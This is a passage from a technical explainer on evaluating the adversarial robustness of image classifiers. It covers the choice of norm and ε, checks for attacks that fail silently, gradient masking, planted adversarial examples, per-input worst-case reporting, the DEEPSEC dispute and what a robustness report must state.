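The gain is clearest under ℓ2, where the new set lowered one ImageNet defense from 20.3% to 15.5%. In the most common test, a single ε under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger and needs fewer queries, at most about 6,700 per image on these defenses. That test favours AutoAttack, because the sets are designed for the whole curve. The whole-curve comparison may favour the sets a little, because AutoAttack's curve is drawn with straight lines between ten test points. These lines run above the true curve wherever it bends upwards, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

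The study has two main limitations. First, the index depends on a fixed pool of defenses and attacks. Adding a stronger defense would lower every other defense's score without changing their order, while adding a better attack could change both the scores and the order. Scionis and colleagues have published the pool so that new defenses can be scored against the same frontier. Second, all the attacks use gradients, so a defense that masks its gradients could earn a high index without being robust. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, to help detect such cases.

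The index also covers every perturbation size up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, so a model is counted as robust for keeping the original label even where a person would no longer agree with it. An evaluator can avoid this by computing the area only up to the largest ε at which people still read most attacked images correctly.

### Why one norm does not stand in for another

The study's clearest result concerns the choice of norm. This table gives the index and rank of five CIFAR-10 defenses under each norm, out of 20:

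| Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 72.2% (1st) | 17.3% (18th) | 19.9% (18th) | 13.5% (18th) |
| ℓ1 | 63.4% (3rd) | 81.9% (1st) | 73.9% (3rd) | 43.3% (16th) |
| ℓ2 | 50.1% (5th) | 64.1% (2nd) | 82.0% (1st) | 54.5% (12th) |
| ℓ∞ | 36.0% (13th) | 25.5% (14th) | 54.2% (16th) | 87.7% (1st) |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 64.6% (2nd) | 60.0% (3rd) | 60.4% (7th) | 45.6% (15th) |

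The best defense under each norm was trained against that norm, and the best under ℓ∞ ranked in the bottom half under every other norm. These networks differ in size and training data, but a more closely matched pair shows the same pattern. The ℓ2 defense in the table has a counterpart from the same paper, with the same design but trained against ℓ∞. The counterpart ranks 9th under ℓ∞, ahead of the ℓ2 version at 12th, but only 13th under ℓ2 and 19th under ℓ0.

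The conventional CIFAR-10 limits show why this happens. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image slightly, for a total change of up to 96 and a Euclidean length of up to 1.7. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 rules that out, but lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ1 limit of 12 lets the attacker change 12 values from 0 to 1. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks hasn't been trained on these larger changes to a few values.

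Sharma and Chen exploited this gap on the defended MNIST network from Madry and colleagues. Their attack kept the total change small and ignored the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They made the images using three undefended networks, and 94.5% of the images also fooled the defended one. The average total change was 34, about an eighth of what PGD needed for a similar success rate.

Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, but the images they show come from a weaker setting that succeeded 39.9% of the time. They also did not ask other people to label the images. Tramèr and colleagues changed the actual digit in over half their ℓ0 attempts by altering about 26 pixels, a total change of at most 26. Some of the images from Sharma and Chen's stronger settings may therefore no longer show the original digit.

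Some robustness carries over from one norm to another. Dong and colleagues found that networks trained with PGD under ℓ∞ were also fairly robust under ℓ2. On ImageNet, where all ten defenses in the 2026 study were trained against ℓ∞, the same three ranked in the top four under every norm. But the evaluator has to measure that transfer, and RobustBench's leaderboards cover only ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The threat model should determine the main norm. For example, Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 for binary features, where a small change to a single value is meaningless. A defense that claims general robustness to small perturbations needs tests under at least one norm that spreads the change across the input, such as ℓ∞, and one that concentrates it in a few values, such as ℓ1.

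### A curve or a single value

Fixing ε lets readers compare a new defense with the more than 120 evaluations that Croce and colleagues had collected by the time of their paper, and it concentrates the computing budget on one perturbation size. It also keeps the test within the robustness claimed for the defense. Croce and colleagues note that Carlini had criticized an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for using excessively large perturbations and for testing defenses under threat models they had not trained for. An evaluator who uses a wide range risks the same mistake if they treat every part of it as a fair test.

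The curve takes more computation but prevents a designer from choosing the one ε that suits the defense. An area score loses part of that benefit. As Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show whether a defense is more robust at small or large perturbations, and someone choosing a defense should consider which sizes matter for its use. If an operator would notice anything above 4/255, robust accuracy at 16/255 is irrelevant, even though it raises the area score.

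A curve can also reduce the number of queries needed. Scionis and colleagues describe comparing a new defense with an established one already tested with the 12,000-query set. The evaluator first attacks the new defense with 4,000 queries per image. If its curve is already below the established defense's at every ε, the evaluator can reject it, because more queries cannot raise its curve. In their example, this settled an ℓ∞ comparison with a third of the queries. If the new defense's curve is higher, the evaluator needs to run the remaining 8,000 queries to settle the comparison.

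The full curve of accuracy against ε is most useful for finding unexpected results, but a defense has to succeed at the claimed ε. A reasonable plan is to draw the curve using minimum-distance attacks on about 1,000 images, then run the strongest available attacks on the full test set at the claimed ε and, if it differs, at the conventional ε. A defense meant for subtle attacks should get the same full-set test at a smaller ε, such as 2/255.

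## Checking whether the attack itself failed

An evaluator can check an attack by comparing its result with those of weaker attacks, since the true worst case is unknown. An attacker with more steps, a larger ε or more knowledge of the model could always copy what a weaker attacker did, and so should never do worse. If the stronger attack does worse, it has missed adversarial examples that are known to exist.

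### Five checks, in order

Athalye and colleagues gave a short list of these checks in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues added advice on what to do when one fails. The cheaper ones come first:

| Check | Why it must hold | Likely fault if it doesn't | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps beat one step | The single step is one of the moves open to an iterative attack | The search is stuck or overshoots | Plot the loss at each step for one image; use smaller steps |
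| A larger ε never lowers the success rate | Every perturbation allowed at the smaller ε is still allowed | Settings that suit only a small ε, or unstable arithmetic | Retune the step size; look for zero gradients |
| Unlimited ε gives 100% success | The attacker could swap in an image of another class | Missing gradients, or a loss that leads to a flat region | Check the size of the gradient; change the loss |
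| White-box attacks beat black-box and transfer attacks | A white-box attacker can run those attacks too | Gradient masking | Study the images that only the weaker attack broke; try BPDA or averaging |
| Gradient attacks beat random noise | Guessing is open to every attacker | Severe masking or a bug | Study the images that noise broke, then repair the attack |

For the last check, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred images. The search starts far from the original image and, after each success, accepts only smaller perturbations. Random noise is an inefficient attack in high dimensions, so even a few successes where PGD failed suggest that PGD was not working properly.

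The evaluator should compare attacks image by image. Two attacks that each break 600 of 1,000 images have the same success rate, even if each breaks 100 images that the other misses. One or two such misses in a thousand images are normal, because no practical attack is perfect.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an attack that failed the second check. When Auto-PGD attacked a network trained on voting data, its results did not change monotonically as ε grew. The networks in the study were often so confident that their gradients were zero, and a modified DLR loss solved the problem.

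### A published defense that failed the checks

SABRE, a defense accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, processes each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found that SABRE's published results broke several of these rules. Accuracy was higher under 100-step PGD than under single-step FGSM. Reported accuracy was about 92.66% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image solid gray. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. GPT-4, a language model, identified the last two problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and images from the paper.

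The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. SABRE's processing step already had a useful gradient, but the code applied BPDA anyway, which replaced it with a much worse one. Carlini changed one line to remove this replacement step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to 0%.

The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini attacked each with another tiny change. Against the last version, PGD *raised* CIFAR-10 accuracy to 100%. An attack that makes a model more accurate is moving in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed the sign of the step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

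### An invented diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester attacks 1,000 images at ε = 8/255. One FGSM step leaves 40% accuracy, but PGD with 100 steps leaves 55%. The true robust accuracy can't be above 40%, so at least 150 of the images that survived PGD have adversarial examples within ε. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. **Check the settings.** PGD starts at the original image with a step size of 8/255, so its first step is identical to FGSM. It must have found the same adversarial examples and then moved away from them, because the code returns only the last point. When the tester keeps any point that fools the model, accuracy falls to 36%.
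2. **Plot the loss.** For several images, the loss swings up and down instead of climbing. With a step size of 1/255 the swings stop, and accuracy falls to 29%.
3. **Run a gradient-free attack.** It is weaker overall, leaving 38%, but it breaks 60 images that PGD missed. On those images the model is almost certain of the right label and the gradient is zero. The tester replaces cross-entropy with the DLR loss, and accuracy falls to 22%. The gradient-free attack now breaks only one image that PGD misses.
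4. **Repeat the other checks.** Success rises with ε and reaches 100% without a limit, random noise breaks nothing new, and doubling the steps changes almost nothing.

The tester can now report 22% as an upper bound. The lower of the two original figures, 40%, is also a correct upper bound, but it is nearly twice as high.

### Gradient-free attacks as a test for masking

A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs, so a useless gradient doesn't stop it. Uesato and colleagues used *simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation* (SPSA), which estimates the gradient by trial:

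1. Choose a random direction v by giving every pixel value either +1 or −1.
2. Measure the loss after moving the image a distance δ along v, and again after moving it δ the opposite way.
3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2δ and multiply by v.
4. Average the result over many random directions, take a step, and project back inside the limit.

The earlier classifier rounds each value to the nearest 0.1 and computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂, so its gradient at the input (1, 0.5) is zero. With δ = 0.1 and v = (1, 1), the two scores are 5.7 and 4.3, which gives an estimate of (7, 7). With v = (1, −1), they are 4.9 and 5.1, which gives (−1, 1). The average is (3, 4), the gradient of the score without rounding. With δ = 0.01, rounding would cancel every move and the estimate would be zero, so δ needs to be chosen carefully.

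Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend, whose long purification loop makes ordinary gradients vanish. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their replication had 75% accuracy against the strongest attack from PixelDefend's original evaluation, but 10% against SPSA. On ImageNet at 2/255, a JPEG compression defense had 15% accuracy against adversarial examples made on the undefended network, and 0% against SPSA.

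On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 47% accuracy compared with 51% for SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues took this as support for PGD on ordinary differentiable networks, though they called it "far from conclusive".

A gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one is much stronger evidence of gradient masking than a loss is evidence against it, because a badly tuned gradient-free attack can lose even when there is masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on several kinds of classifier for small greyscale images. SPSA was weaker on all but one, and the paper concludes that only that classifier masks its gradients. But it averaged SPSA's estimates over 16 random directions for most models and 32 for one kind. For an image with 784 values and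 a roughly linear loss, an average over 16 directions has a correlation of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. With that setting, SPSA might lose to PGD even on a model with some masking.

Using more than one gradient-free attack reduces this risk. Square Attack doesn't estimate gradients, and RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack leaves the model with lower accuracy than the gradient attacks do. SPSA and Square Attack both need the model's scores, which a defense can round or hide. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend adding an attack that needs only the top label, such as the Boundary Attack.

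### Why randomized models fool them

SPSA subtracts two nearly equal outputs, so a little noise can hide the difference. Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.1 along v and δ is 0.001, so the two losses differ by 0.0002. If the model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each output, the noise in the difference is about 0.0014, seven times the signal. Even after averaging 200 repetitions, the noise would still be half the size of the signal.

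*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that noise of this size can stop finite difference attacks without reducing the model's accuracy. The noise does not stop white-box or transfer attacks. Averaging repeated queries helps the attacker, but *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) finds that the improvement is limited when the defense's noise is large compared with the attacker's test moves. A randomized model can therefore pass the black-box check even though its gradients are also useless.

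To get around this, Carlini and colleagues advise switching the randomness off by fixing one random choice and attacking that version. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't the cause, and the attack is probably faulty. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether randomness was making attacks fail by resetting the random seed before every prediction. DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, kept 88% accuracy against Auto-PGD with its original random noise and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns brought accuracy back to 83%. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness came from its denoising and not from chance. But even the 67% may reflect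 a flawed attack, since Kassis and colleagues later found faulty gradients in all the earlier implementations.

### When a transfer attack wins

Transfer attacks provide another comparison that randomness doesn't spoil so easily. The evaluator makes adversarial examples on a similar model, ideally the same network without the defense's unusual parts, and tries them on the full defense. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, did this with a defense that looks at noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. On 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, the results were:

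| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps on the full defense | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' predictions, transferred to the full defense | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The transferred attack beat the direct one by 21 points, which suggested that the defense's rule for combining predictions was one cause of masking. A plot of the loss around one image showed the other cause. The plot was full of spikes, and most of them disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed the randomness.

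This defense had looked convincing partly because an attack with unlimited ε worked on it. Starting from a blank image and aiming for "cat", the attack produced cat-like features. Gradients can evidently be useful over large distances but useless within a small ε, so passing the unlimited-ε check is only weak evidence against gradient masking at 8/255.

The first version of this re-evaluation also had a bug. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's perturbation limit from the previous attack's output, so the final perturbations could be ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and test them with a separate script that uses the original defense and data. Every evaluator should do this, since none of the five checks detects an attack that violates the threat model.

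### Indicators of attack failure

The five checks compare final results, which can show that an attack failed but often not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look inside the run. They define six indicators, each with its own repair:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
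| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by an average of at least 10% across 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over the randomness |
| Silent success | The last point fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
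| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks for the first two faults on about ten images before running the attack, because either one makes a full run pointless. The evaluator then checks for the next three using the finished run. If none of them explains why the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an unlimited attack on a few images. Silent success was common and affected the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries.

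Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defenses, using 100 images for each:

| Defense | Main fault in the original attack | Accuracy before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Confidence so high that gradients vanished | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Followed unstable gradients and discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Did not average over randomness | 32% | 0% |
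| Ensemble diversity | Stopped after ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector only) | Steps too small to make progress | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attacked a copy without the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Got trapped in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

No indicator triggered on an undefended network with 0% accuracy or on an adversarially trained one with 48%, so a sound evaluation can pass the method's checks. Researchers already knew that most of the original evaluations were wrong, so the study tested the indicators more than it revealed anything new about the defenses. The MNIST models were attacked at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can be robust. Their low final scores therefore show that the repairs worked but don't show that the defenses would fail at a normal ε.

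On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators were still active for some images after the repair. This was correct, because a stronger attack had already reduced the defense's accuracy under attack to about 0%.

The indicators can also be hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six newer defenses. With no limit on perturbation size, the attack still failed on at least two of ten images for each defense, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. However, five of the six defenses are on RobustBench, where stronger attacks have barely lowered the scores of most adversarially trained models. For such models, the failures may reflect how Auto-PGD behaves at extreme perturbation sizes more than a large error in the score at 8/255.

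### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test: modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Sample random points well inside the ε limit, and others exactly at distance ε.
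2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner points and the original image one label, and the points at distance ε another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network. Every point at distance ε is a valid adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries, to see how hard the task was.

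An evaluation passes if the attack succeeds on at least 95% of images. For a defense with a detector, the attack has to pass twice, once by finding planted examples that the detector accepts and once by finding examples that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both times.

Eleven of 13 published evaluations failed a test of whether their attack could find planted adversarial examples. Two of the 11 were of defenses that nobody had yet broken. In one, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because the code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After that was fixed and the number of attack steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack found all of them, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. In the other, the attack had ignored the defense's detector, and a new attack that accounted for it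 reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Zimmermann and colleagues also report two flawed evaluations that passed the test. In one, the attack used the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't expose this error because the modified network makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, the test was too easy, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

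It matters less if the test fails an attack that works. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defenses they targeted, which suggests that still stronger attacks exist.

The test's main weakness is that its difficulty is adjustable. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random guessing does much worse. A designer who wants to pass still has some room to choose a convenient setting, so the evaluation should report the success rate of random guessing alongside the test score. The test also assumes that the model's last layer is linear, so models without one need their own version.

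Zhang and colleagues later applied the test to the original evaluation of the multi-resolution defense, and the attack found the planted examples only 60% of the time. This was a clear sign that the attack was too weak, and it came before anyone had built a stronger one.

### What an attack's path reveals

PGD leaves a record of every point it visits, and that path may seem to contain information about the model that the final accuracy hides. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this on a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. The study compared three training methods, using 20-step PGD with three restarts to measure robust accuracy:

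| Training | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, at ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, at ε = 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded single PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The average loss rose similarly for both adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that a smooth loss path doesn't measure robustness, and that the number of steps before the label changes separates the models better.

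Two things weaken the evidence for this. The published paths come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have nearly the same accuracy, so their losses should be similar anyway. The number of steps to failure also partly measures robust accuracy, because the images that survive all 20 steps are the ones that count as robust.

The gradient directions are more informative. In the network trained at 0.1, gradients at successive early steps pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.758 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In the network trained at 0.2, the average was only 0.198, yet that network was more robust. Gradients that change direction sharply between steps therefore don't prove that a model is fragile. They might still mean that PGD worked poorly and that 68.24% is too high. A gradient-free attack or AutoAttack could have helped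 to settle this, but Durgule ran neither.

The way the loss changes over an attack's steps is better evidence about the attack than about the model. If the loss swings, stays flat or is still climbing at the end, the attack has a problem that the evaluator can fix.

### The limit of the checks

An attack can pass every check and still be far weaker than the strongest possible attack. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none. An attack that always pushes an image towards the model's second-ranked class, for example, can miss the nearest adversarial example if that example belongs to the third-ranked class. The same attack may still improve with more steps and a larger ε, succeed every time when ε is unlimited, beat noise and black-box attacks, and find every planted example in a two-class network.

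## Combining attacks and reporting the result

After running and checking several attacks, an evaluator should combine their results into one figure that counts an input as robust only if every attack failed on it. A white-box attacker needs only one success, because they can try each attack on a private copy of the model and submit whichever altered image works.

### The per-input worst case

Let A be the set of attacks and a(x) the altered version of input x that attack a returns. Let c(a(x)) be 1 if the model still classifies that version correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over n inputs, robust accuracy is then

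$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\ \min_{a\in A}\, c\big(a(x)\big)$$

The minimum for an input is 1 only if all the attacks failed on it. Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on five inputs that the model classifies correctly:

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | | | broken |
| 2 | broken | broken | | broken |
| 3 | | broken | broken | broken |
| 4 | | | broken | broken |
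| 5 | | | | |
| Accuracy left | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Each attack alone leaves the model with 60% accuracy, so the average over attacks and the result of the best single attack are both 60%. But the model classifies only input 5 correctly under all three attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%.

Adding a useless attack also raises the average over attacks. A fourth attack that never succeeds would raise the average to 70% and leave the worst case at 20%.

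Carlini and colleagues concede that the result from the strongest single attack is often close to the per-input figure. But the per-input figure requires no extra attack runs, and it avoids inconclusive comparisons in which defense A does better against one attack and defense B does better against another.

The same rule applies to the different settings and target classes of a single attack, and to the unaltered input. All the altered inputs have to respect the same norm and ε. Merging ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results gives the accuracy against an attacker who may use either kind of change, which is a legitimate but different threat model.

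With a randomized defense, every extra attack is another chance for the model to fail by luck. If a defense mislabels an image 5% of the time whatever the attacker does, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attacks will seem to succeed. The evaluator should therefore choose the most promising altered image for each input, run the defense on it a fixed number of times with fresh randomness, and count only those runs.

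### The DEEPSEC dispute

A public dispute in 2019 shows what can go wrong when a study summarizes attacks in another way. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), accepted at a leading security conference, presented a platform for comparing attacks and defenses on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The platform's website, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defenses. The platform made adversarial examples on undefended models, then ran the saved images through each defended model. Ling and colleagues averaged each defense's accuracy over the attacks.

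In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) objected that security depends on the most effective attack, not the average one. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC highlighted NAT, a simple form of adversarial training, because it had the highest average accuracy across attacks. NAT had already proved less accurate than PGD adversarial training under every norm when attacks were run directly on the defenses.

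The averages also mixed threat models, so they measured a strategy no real attacker would use. Carlini explains that a DEEPSEC score of 60% means an attacker fails 60% of the time when they pick a norm at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%) and then pick a random attack for that norm.

DEEPSEC's attack success rates were also hard to compare because they had different denominators. DEEPSEC tested defenses only on images that had fooled the undefended model. Two of the attacks, LLC and ILLC, target the class with the lowest predicted probability, LLC in one step and ILLC in many. LLC had fooled the undefended model on 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those also fooled the PGD-trained network. ILLC had fooled the undefended model on all 1,000, and 16.3% of those also fooled the PGD-trained network. LLC therefore looked more than twice as strong, although it had about 52 known successes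 and ILLC had 163. DEEPSEC gave no result for the other 866 LLC images.

Some of DEEPSEC's faults were in its code, so combining the results differently would not have fixed them. DEEPSEC reported that FGSM fooled its MNIST model 30.4% of the time at ε = 0.3, while Carlini's version of FGSM reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC's PGD training used a smaller network than the original method and ran for 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

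DEEPSEC also reported no error bars. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Two single runs of the same attack would differ by more than 10 points about 30% of the time, and a difference that large is enough to reverse many of the comparisons.

In the GitHub discussion *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, Carlini (2019) raised the use of saved images with the developers of the DEEPSEC platform. The repository's owner replied that the DEEPSEC paper had stated at the outset that it considered an attacker who knows the model but isn't aware of any defense. The owner added that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, that nobody can prove one is the best, and that the code could attack most of the defended models directly if a user swapped in those models' files.

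Carlini answered that the abstract and conclusions should have stated this scope too, because the paper called existing defenses "more or less effective" without qualification. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted it as evidence that defenses withstand white-box attacks.

Adaptive attacks do depend on skill, as the owner said, but every successful attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. An evaluator can therefore improve on images made for a different model without a provably best attack. Limiting the evaluation to saved images doesn't justify reporting averages either, since an attacker with only those images would still choose the ones that transfer best.

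### What the report must state

Readers need enough detail to judge how far a reported figure may be from the truth. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, split that gap into three parts. They define four versions of the risk, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified:

- R₁ allows every change that leaves the image looking almost the same to a person.
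- R₂ allows only changes within a norm limit.
- R₃ checks only the point within that limit where a substitute loss, such as cross-entropy, is highest.
- R₄ checks only the point that a particular search, such as PGD, finds.

The total gap is

$$R_1-R_4=(R_1-R_2)+(R_2-R_3)+(R_3-R_4)$$

The norm and ε determine the first part, the loss determines the second, and the search settings determine the third, so a report has to state all of these choices. At large ε, changes within the norm limit sometimes alter how an image looks, and the first part can then be negative. Xia and colleagues assume that changes within the limit never alter how an image looks.

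The second part is the easiest to overlook, because an attack can maximize its loss and still fail to cause a misclassification. Suppose one perturbation gives the right class a probability of 0.36 and two wrong classes 0.32 each. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.36, or 1.02, and the predicted label is still right. Another perturbation gives the right class 0.45 and the wrong classes 0.50 and 0.05, so the predicted label is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy will select the first perturbation.

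Xia and colleagues found that some failed attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network raised the loss as much as successful ones did, but spread the model's confidence over several wrong classes.

A full report covers the following items:

| What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Dataset, number of inputs and method of choosing them | Readers can't estimate the sampling error or rule out a choice of images that are hard to attack |
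| Clean accuracy on the same inputs | A robust accuracy of 50% may go with a clean accuracy of 95% or of 55% |
| Norm | ε = 0.5 is the usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, but under ℓ∞ it allows an attacker to turn every image gray |
| ε and the range of pixel values | Readers may misread ε by a factor of 255 |
| Attack, library and version | Implementations of one attack can differ greatly in strength |
| Loss | Readers can't tell whether vanishing gradients or scattered confidence stopped the attack |
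| Steps and step size | Ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, so the attack can't use a limit of 8/255 |
| Restarts | A robust input looks the same as an unlucky starting point |
| Targets | A 10% success rate at reaching one chosen class doesn't mean 90% accuracy, because the model may give other wrong labels |
| Queries per input | A black-box attack may have failed only because it ran out of queries |
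| Randomness: runs per image and the rule for counting a failure | One error in ten runs and a majority vote can give very different accuracies |
| For a detector, its threshold and the share of clean inputs it rejects | A detector can catch every attack by rejecting everything |
| Code and model weights | Nobody can check the other items |

A detector's threshold must also stay the same across attacks, because the defender has to choose it before the attack arrives. An unfinished draft of Carlini's *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* notes that DEEPSEC adjusted its detectors separately for each attack. The share of clean images the detectors rejected still varied between 1.5% and 9.0%, so their detection rates weren't comparable.

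Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release the exact weights they tested and a one-line command that runs the whole defense on a given input. Simple, correct code is more useful to someone checking the result than code that runs a large evaluation quickly, which designers often prefer. Missing code slows re-testing, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them when they re-tested those defenses.

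The report should also explain how the evaluator chose the attack settings, since this shows how far the attacks were adapted to the defense. Reporting a few varied, carefully tuned attacks is more informative than reporting many nearly identical ones.

### The scale of ε

Researchers write the usual CIFAR-10 limit in several ways that look interchangeable but aren't quite. The last column shows the largest change an attacker can make if the finished image has to be an ordinary file with whole-number pixel values:

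| Written as | Range of pixel values | Size in steps of 1/255 | Whole steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 to 255 | 8 | 8 |
| 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.031 | 0 to 1 | 7.905 | 7 |
| 0.03 | 0 to 1 | 7.65 | 7 |

Most tests keep the decimals, so the practical difference is small. On the adversarially trained network that Redgrave and Czajka tested, accuracy fell by about 5.2 points for each extra 1/255 of perturbation between 4/255 and 8/255. At that rate, testing at 0.03 instead of 8/255 would raise robust accuracy by about 1.8 points, and testing at 0.031 would raise it by about 0.5. Differences this small could change the order of two similar defenses, but they wouldn't make a fragile model look robust.

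Confusing the scales is far more serious. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8 allows any change to the image. If they run from 0 to 255, ε = 0.031 is about a thirtieth of one step, and rounding to whole pixel values removes the perturbation. Some networks take inputs from −1 to 1, where a limit of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 16/255.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum give the limits that Madry and colleagues used as 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, and state the pixel range for each. A reader who missed the ranges would think the CIFAR-10 limit was 27 times larger, when it is actually smaller. The safest way to report a limit or step size is as a fraction together with the pixel range, such as "ε = 8/255, pixel values from 0 to 1".

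### When a paper leaves out a setting

Many papers omit at least one of these items, and the appendix and released code are the first places to look for it. Carlini's draft notes that DEEPSEC's table of settings gave no iteration counts for the gradient attacks. In the released code, DEEPSEC's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack used five binary-search steps, while the original code uses ten.

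The code may also contradict the paper. For one single-step attack on CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC's paper gave ε = 0.05, but the instructions with its code suggested 0.1. A reader should then record both values and ask the authors which one produced the published result.

Asking authors questions can also uncover errors, as it did with the perturbation bug in the first attack on the multi-resolution defense. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent* (2025), an attempt to reproduce the attack with separate code that tracked the size of each perturbation gave inconsistent results. Examining the attackers' private repository then showed perturbations building up beyond 8/255, and their first author confirmed the error by email. The published paper alone wouldn't have been enough to find the cause.

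If the authors don't answer, the reader can rerun the attack. It makes sense to measure clean accuracy first, because a mismatch with the paper suggests that the weights or image processing differ. The reader can then try likely values for the missing setting. A value that reproduces the published accuracy is plausible but not certain, since several values can give the same result.

When none of this works, the entry should be "not reported", because filling in the conventional value would present a guess as data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum faced this problem when comparing four attacks on undefended ImageNet networks. One had an ℓ∞ limit of 10/256, another had 8/256, a third could change 1,024 pixels completely, and the paper behind the fourth, LGV, gave no limit. The attack with the 10/256 limit succeeded 93.48% of the time on average, compared with 72.4% for LGV. They suspected that a better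 algorithm and unequal limits both contributed to the gap, but they couldn't separate the two effects. Assuming 8/256 for LGV would have made the comparison look much fairer than it was.

### Borrowed clean accuracies

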